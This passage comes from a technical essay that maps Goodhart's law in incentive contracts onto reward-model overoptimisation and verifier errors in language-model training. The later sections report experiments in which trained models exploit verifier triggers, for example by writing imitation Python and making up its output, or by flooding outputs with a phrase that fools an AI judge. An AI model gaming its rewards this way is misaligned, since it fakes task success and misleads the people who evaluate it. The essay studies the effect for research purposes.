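Under either penalty, a developer who overestimates r sets the weight too low. Liu and colleagues suggest collecting gold rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, calculating a confidence interval for r and using its lower end. With 100 labelled responses and a sample correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval for r is 0.34 to 0.63, which corresponds to tangent weights from 2.8 down to 1.2.

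That interval assumes that the rewards are roughly normal, and it does not protect against rare disasters. If a sample in the three-response example contains no fabrication, the two rewards agree perfectly, r appears to be 1, and both penalty weights are zero. Optimising without a penalty then produces the fabrication every time, with a gold reward of −5.

For proxies trained to predict gold rewards directly, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error of at most ε times the variance of gold reward implies r ≥ 1 − ε. A tighter bound is r ≥ √(1 − ε), because even the best rescaling of a proxy with correlation r leaves a mean squared error of (1 − r²) times that variance. An error of 10% of the variance therefore implies a correlation of at least about 0.95. But the error must be averaged over the base policy's behaviour, so estimating it from a small sample has the same problem with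 rare responses.

Choosing r by trial and error did not recover the correlation either. The best weights in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments correspond to r = 0.98 in every simulation, but Liu and colleagues chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 for the same tasks. In the tomato task, worst-case training improved on the base policy's gold reward of 5.96 when r was between 0.2 and 0.6, but at r = 0.7 it fell to 0.16. Gold reward also fell to 0.13 at r = 0.1, where the penalty should have been heavy enough to keep the policy close to where it started. Errors in estimating the divergence can apparently reduce reward as much as a wrong r.

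For a chatbot, the guarantee can also depend on whether the developer measures the correlation before or after subtracting each prompt's average rewards. Suppose two thirds of prompts have two equally likely responses, one with a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1, the other with a proxy reward of 0 and a gold reward of −1. The remaining prompts have only one possible response, with a proxy reward of −1 and a gold reward of 0. Over all prompts, r is 0.5. Always giving the better response raises both rewards, but θ and φ are both 60 degrees, so the developer gets no guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to show that, for any r below 1, their bound may be impossible to raise above zero even when an improvement exists. If she subtracts each prompt's averages first, as she should anyway, the correlation is 1 and the bound equals the actual gain.

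### Behaviour the base policy never shows

The correlation places no limit on the gold reward of something the base policy never does, so the theorems apply only to policies that never do it either. Trained policies sometimes do. In the tomato task, the policy with Laidlaw's penalty spent 0.025% of its time in combinations of state and action that did not occur in 1,000 runs of the base policy. Liu and colleagues left these out when they calculated the policy's worst case of −1.5. If the gold reward in those combinations were 10,000 standard deviations below average, the worst case would be −4.0.

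Language models are in a somewhat better position because they usually give every possible response some probability, which a developer can calculate for both the old model and the new one. If training raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, it adds 100 million to the chi-squared divergence, so an exact penalty would prevent the change even if nobody has seen the response. But the penalty is the same whether the rare response is disastrous or excellent.

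### Worst case or average

Baker's firm chooses the piece rate that gives the highest surplus on average, rather than in the worst kind of month. Suppose the developer also maximises the average and regards every direction u as equally likely. The average of u·a is then zero, so her expected gold gain is rG, with no penalty term. For any positive r she should optimise the proxy as hard as she can, unless the divergence itself makes her worse off.

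The worst case is also very unlikely if u is random. With about 10,000 possible responses, the part of a that lies across the proxy would typically have around 1% of its worst-case effect, and the effect would be a gain as often as a loss. The tangent rule would then give up a lot of gold reward to guard against a very unlikely loss. But u may not be random. Reward models tend to make their largest errors on responses unlike their training data, and a search for high proxy rewards will favour responses with positive errors. The part across the proxy is then more likely to do harm than good, so some penalty is justified even for a developer who cares only about the average.

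## Do regressional and extremal Goodhart match noise and distortion?

The harm from a proxy's errors depends partly on whether they are random or follow a pattern. Economists similarly divide a measure's faults into noise and distortion, while Manheim and Garrabrant separate regressional from extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart does not match noise, and extremal Goodhart matches distortion only when the misalignment gets worse as the incentive gets stronger.

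### The definitions

Manheim and Garrabrant model the error in regressional Goodhart as normally distributed, and they consider some selection for error unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In one, called model insufficiency, someone fits a simplified model of the relationship between measure and goal to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a slight curve. The simplification does little harm until selection reaches cases where the curve matters. In the other, a change of regime, the relationship itself is different in extreme cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual link between its readings and storm damage no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

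Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, not just select. Gibbons's example of accounting earnings and the stock price fits causal Goodhart, because both follow the business cycle, but a manager who raises this year's earnings does not thereby raise the firm's value. Manheim and Garrabrant put incentive schemes under adversarial Goodhart and call the results "cobra effects", after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In their formula, the agent's new goal is his old goal plus the measure. The scientist paid per patent has this objective when b = 1, since he maximises the measure minus his cost of effort.

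Strictly speaking, then, distortion in a pay contract is already a cobra effect. But Manheim and Garrabrant add that an agent under such a scheme can himself produce regressional or extremal effects, so we can still ask which he produces. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically while the adversarial type depends on agents, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, whereas in the regressional model the measure equals the goal plus the same kind of error however hard anyone selects.

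### When the agent learns of the error

As Baker's model shows, an error in the measure distorts a risk-neutral agent's effort only if he learns of it before he acts. What economists call noise arises after he acts, so it does not distort his effort.

Suppose the scientist's idea is worth either 1 or 3 per unit of effort, with equal probability. The number of patents per unit of effort equals that value plus an error of +1 or −1, also equally likely and independent of the value. He always knows the value before he starts, and an effort of e costs him ½e².

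| When he learns of the error | Best piece rate | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| After working | 1 | 2.50 |
| Before working | 0.83 | 2.08 |

If he learns of the error only afterwards, he expects one patent for each unit of value, and a piece rate of 1 achieves the first-best. If he knows it beforehand, he works too hard on the ideas that are easy to patent and too little on the others, and the firm loses a sixth of the surplus. The error's size and its correlation with value are the same in both cases.

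A reward model's errors resemble the errors the scientist sees beforehand. For any given response the score is fixed, so best-of-n sampling can pick a response because its score is too high. Regressional Goodhart therefore corresponds to the information Baker's agent has before he acts. Noise in the economists' sense corresponds instead to a grader that makes a new random mistake each time it scores a response.

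Luck in a measure can be harmless when the measure sets pay but cause regressional Goodhart when it is used for selection. Suppose a firm pays 100 risk-neutral scientists per patent, and ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in their patent counts. The luck does not distort their effort. But if the firm then promotes the scientist with the most patents, it selects for luck as well as ability. Measured in standard deviations of ability, the winner's patent count is on average 3.5 above the mean, but the winner's ability is only 1.8 above it.

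### How much of the gain is real

Gao and colleagues give a formula for this shortfall. If the proxy equals the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normal, then each extra unit of proxy reward brings an expected gain in gold reward of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

This is a regression coefficient. The covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), because the error is independent, and dividing it by the variance of the proxy gives the fraction above. It is also r², since

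$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,\,X+Z)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(X+Z)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, r is 0.71. Half of the apparent gain is then real and half is error, as it was for the promoted scientist.

Pairing regressional Goodhart with noise is probably appealing partly because their formulas look alike. In the pay contract, the factor for risk is |p|²/(|p|² + ρσ²), which, like the regressional factor, has the form of signal divided by signal plus noise. But it contains ρ, the agent's risk aversion, so it equals 1 for a risk-neutral agent. The regressional factor doesn't depend on risk aversion and applies to any optimiser that can select on the error.

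Gao and colleagues point out that if regressional Goodhart is the only Goodhart effect, gold reward must keep rising with the proxy. In the multitask contract, gross value also keeps rising with the performance measure when the cosine between the measure and true value is positive.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, and its remedy is Bayes' rule. The designer uses the rule to replace each score with the gold reward she should expect given that score. If all the scores are equally reliable, this shrinks them in the same proportion, which corrects her expectations but leaves her choice unchanged. It can improve her choice if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one response scores 3, with an error variance three times the variance of gold reward, and another scores 2, with an error variance equal to that of gold reward. Their expected gold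 rewards are 0.75 and 1, so she should choose the response with the lower score.

### A fall requires the angle to change

Under the linear contract, gross value cannot rise and then fall, because effort always moves in the direction p and each unit of effort adds the same value. A small change to the model produces such a fall.

Suppose a hospital pays a doctor b for each test. The first few tests help patients, but later ones mostly lead to false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so the value of an amount of testing a is a − a²/2. The measure is a and the doctor's cost of effort is a²/2, so he chooses a = b. Gross value is then b − b²/2, which peaks at b = 1, while the surplus after subtracting his cost is b − b², which peaks at b = 0.5. Between those two rates, more testing still helps patients, but by less than it costs the doctor, and above b = 1 it harms them.

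With only one action, the doctor cannot misallocate effort, and does exactly the first-best amount at b = 0.5. The angle can only be 0 or 180 degrees, and it flips at a = 1. With two tasks, it can widen gradually. Suppose a writer can improve an article's accuracy by x and add y to its length. The article's value to readers is x + y − y²/2, the measure is x + y, and the cost of effort is (x² + y²)/2. She then chooses x = y = b.

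| Piece rate b | Alignment at that point | Gross value | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.32 | 1.5 | −7.5 |

Here "alignment" is the cosine between the marginal products at the writer's current efforts. It is perfect when she starts, so the linear formula would give b = 1, but the best rate is 0.67. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. In articles of ordinary length, y²/2 is too small to notice, so a measure that ignores it seems to work. Gross value stops rising when the cosine reaches zero, just as gold reward stops rising when its covariance with the proxy under the current policy reaches zero.

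Even if every unit of effort keeps its value, gross value can also fall when a stronger incentive changes the direction effort moves. The contractor's first small bonus moved eight hours from care to speed and reduced the value to the homeowner by a quarter. In the three-response example, each response's gold reward is fixed, but optimisation first replaces evasive responses with sound ones and later sound ones with fabrications.

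A missing task can have this effect too. Gao and colleagues compare extremal Goodhart to a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy leaves out some of the features that matter and, under certain conditions, optimising the proxy causes an unlimited loss. In a simple version, an agent divides his day between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and value is the sum of the logarithms of the two shares. If he starts with 30% of his day on the measured task, paying him for that task first moves him to an even split, which raises value from −1.56 to −1.39. By the time he spends 90% on it, value has fallen to −2.41, and it keeps falling without limit as the unmeasured share approaches zero.

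Economists would call this distortion, and AI researchers call its effect extremal. The professor who was paid only for publications also had an unmeasured task, teaching, but the university's gross value never fell because paying for research did not take time away from his teaching.

When value is a curved function of testing, the best incentive also depends on how capable the agent is. Let the doctor's cost be a²/(2k), where a higher k makes the work easier for him. He then chooses a = kb, and the best rate is 1/(k + 1). In the linear model it would be 1 for every k. If k rises from 1 to 4 while the hospital keeps paying 0.5, testing rises from 0.5 to 2, gross value falls from 0.375 to zero, and the surplus falls from 0.25 to −0.5. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind for AI systems that pursue a fixed, imperfect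 objective. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, but limiting the system's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes.

### The case for the simple pairing

The pairing does separate two effects seen in experiments, which Gao and colleagues associate with α and β_fit. They link α to regressional Goodhart because proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gap between that slope and α is then the part of the gain that was never real. With normally distributed rewards and equal variances, for example, proxy reward would rise by 2d and gold reward by d. The β_fit term lowers gold reward as the policy leaves the region where the reward model was trained.

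In their formula for replacing the reward model k times, only the β_fit term changes, so collecting new comparisons would reduce extremal losses but not regressional ones. β_fit also falls as the reward model gets larger, which they interpret as a gain in robustness.

However, the split between α and β_fit does not match the split between noise and distortion. In the linear contract, noise and distortion both reduce the gains without reversing them, so distortion with a constant angle would belong with α. The interpretation of β_fit is also less certain than the curve. Gao and colleagues infer extremal Goodhart from the fall in gold reward, but they acknowledge that regressional errors with a different distribution could also cause that fall.

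### Rare, very large errors

Suppose half of all responses have a gold reward of 1 and the other half have a gold reward of 0. The proxy equals the gold reward, except that a fault adds between 10 and 1,000 points to the proxy for one response in a thousand, regardless of quality. Under best-of-n sampling, average gold reward is 0.5 at n = 1 and 0.99 at n = 10. It then falls to 0.68 at n = 1,000 and to about 0.5 at n = 10,000, where the selected response almost always has a fault. The error is independent of the gold reward, as in regressional Goodhart, yet average gold reward still rises and then falls as n grows.

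El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how this depends on the error's distribution. They select the cases with the highest measure and ask what happens to the goal as the selection becomes stricter:

- With a normal goal and a normal error, the correlation among the selected cases goes to zero, but very slowly, and the goal keeps rising.
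- With a goal between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the goal reaches a plateau and further selection does nothing.
- With the same goal and a power-law error, the goal rises and then falls back to its average without any selection.

A power law makes very large errors much more common than a normal distribution does. In the plotted example, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99999 over all cases, but the goal still falls back to its average as selection gets stricter. If the goal has an even heavier tail than the error, stricter selection makes the measure more reliable, because extremely high values of the measure then usually occur with extremely high values of the goal.

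They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, which is to select a share of at least √(1/r² − 1). At r = 0.9 this is the top 48%, hardly more selective than taking the better of two. The rule is too strict in general, since in one of their examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm appears only when selection reaches about one in four million.

A KL penalty does not necessarily prevent this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. Rewards above a million then have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises that probability to one in 100,000 gains about 15 in average proxy reward at a KL divergence of only 0.0003.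 It behaves like the base policy the rest of the time, so its gold reward hardly changes unless the rare responses are extraordinarily good or bad. The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is about 100 million.

Real reward models don't seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, and the scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normally distributed. A sample of that size gives little information about one-in-a-million responses, so they also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring result of that search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of about 13.

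They also prove that gold reward can rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward. They therefore attribute the fall that Gao and colleagues observed to errors that depend on gold reward. However, they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

Such dependence can be quite mild. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward is standard normal and the proxy equals gold reward except when gold reward is between −1 and 1, where the proxy adds a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Average gold reward is 0.74 among responses that score at least 1, but only 0.57 among those that score at least 2 and 0.32 among those that score at least 4, because most of the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors. As the threshold rises further, the average recovers and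 approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because mediocre responses with gold reward near 1 need slightly less error than the others to reach any given score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selection can drive the goal to minus infinity if the largest errors occur where the goal is worst, even when the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal.

### Random and systematic errors in training

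Recent experiments with verifiable rewards test the distinction directly. A verifier accepts or rejects each answer, and researchers can add errors to its decisions while still knowing which answers are correct. The errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response.

Let f₊ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and f₋ the chance that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, the expected reward is f₊ for a wrong answer and 1 − f₋ for a correct one. The difference is J = 1 − f₊ − f₋. The vector p equals J times the vector v, so random errors change the scaling but leave the alignment at 1 as long as J is positive.

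This also explains why random errors can lower the final result under a KL penalty. They reduce the effective optimisation pressure from β to Jβ. Suppose the base policy answers correctly half the time and β is 2. With a perfect verifier, the best policy is right 88% of the time. If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6 and accuracy falls to 77%. Raising β to 3.3 restores it to 88%.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using verifiers with different errors. The table gives the percentage of correct test answers after training.

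| Verifier error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

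Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2. Random errors mostly slowed learning, as expected from the argument about J, although OLMo lost more than Qwen. The systematic rejections did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Qwen switched to Chinese when a verifier rejected every answer in English.

Systematic acceptance did far more damage, and the result depended on what else the responses with the accepted word contained. Responses with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, so the models kept some of their skill until nearly every response earned a reward and learning stalled. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote imitation code and made up its output.

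Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true verifier, of the responses that contain it. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but their initial frequencies were 12.8% and 5.9%. Training ended with a true reward of 0.02 for the first phrase and 0.89 for the second.

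The base correlation would have given little warning. Even if every response containing "reason step by" had been wrong, the correlation between the verifier's verdict and correctness would have started at about 0.7.

The error rate would not have done so either. When Egashira and colleagues kept only one side of the interval around the correct answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes but training went worse, probably because all the remaining errors pushed the answers in one direction. The model did not exploit the trigger "python" when the verifier accepted it only half the time. A correct answer then earned 1, and the trigger earned only ½ on average.

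The exact KL-penalised policy cannot by itself explain a collapse in correctness. It multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the proportion of correct responses among them stays the same. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, correctness on that prompt therefore cannot fall. For "reason step by", this policy would have left more than half the answers correct. In real training, the policy learns patterns that many responses share, so the proportion of correct responses among those accepted can change.

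Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the condition for such a reversal. Let A be the share of responses the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so that correctness is A(1 − q). When A rises, the verifier's reward rises too, but correctness falls if A times the rate of increase in q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase in A. For example, if A rises from 0.60 to 0.62 and q from 0.10 to 0.14, correctness falls from 0.540 to 0.533.

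Their condition for q to grow again depends on angles:

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,|s_H-s_G|^2>0.$$

Each s is the direction of parameter change that makes one group of responses more likely. H stands for wrong responses that the verifier accepts, G for correct ones and N for rejected ones. The dot product is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong responses over correct ones. The second term grows with q, so exploitation can lead to more exploitation.

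Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect this from the verifier's records alone, because the records would look the same if all the accepted responses were correct. Someone has to check a sample of those responses in another way.

Other studies mostly show the same pattern. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that when a model grades itself, errors that depend on its own behaviour do much more harm than independent errors at the same rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of verifier errors matters more than how often they occur. One of the surveyed studies trained a model against an AI judge that could be fooled by stock opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

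Gupta and Joshi also find systematic errors that a policy cannot exploit. Incomplete software tests, for instance, raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems. Other errors lower accuracy gradually. Answer keys containing a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when the mistakes replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. The plateaus and collapses in Egashira and colleagues' experiments came from errors that the model could learn to trigger. Best-of-n sampling can select any single response that scores well by chance, but a trained model has to find a pattern it can repeat.

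Random errors in rewards can harm training. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. Training uses a limited number of samples, so noise can impair learning even though the policy is risk-neutral. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21 points from completely random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why.

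Calling errors in an answer key "random" can mislead, because these errors never average out. A random number stays in the key for its question, so the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested both the answer keys containing a model's mistakes and keys containing random numbers. According to Egashira and colleagues, the random keys did more harm.

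### The correspondences that survive

| In contracts | In reward learning | Effect of stronger incentives or optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise the agent cannot foresee | New random errors each time the grader scores a response | Neither can be selected for; noise costs a risk premium in contracts and slows learning in training |
| Variation the agent sees before acting, as in Baker's model | Errors fixed to each response (regressional Goodhart) | Part of the response goes to the error; true value keeps rising if the errors are normal and independent of it |
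| Distortion with a constant angle | A proxy–gold correlation that stays constant | True value rises more slowly but does not fall if the cosine is positive |
| Distortion that grows with effort, or tasks that compete for time | Extremal Goodhart, or errors the policy can learn to exploit | True value can rise and then fall |
| Luck that affects both measure and value | Differences between prompts that affect both rewards | The overall correlation overstates how well the measure works |
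| Risk aversion, ρ | No counterpart in ordinary training | Lowers the best piece rate only |
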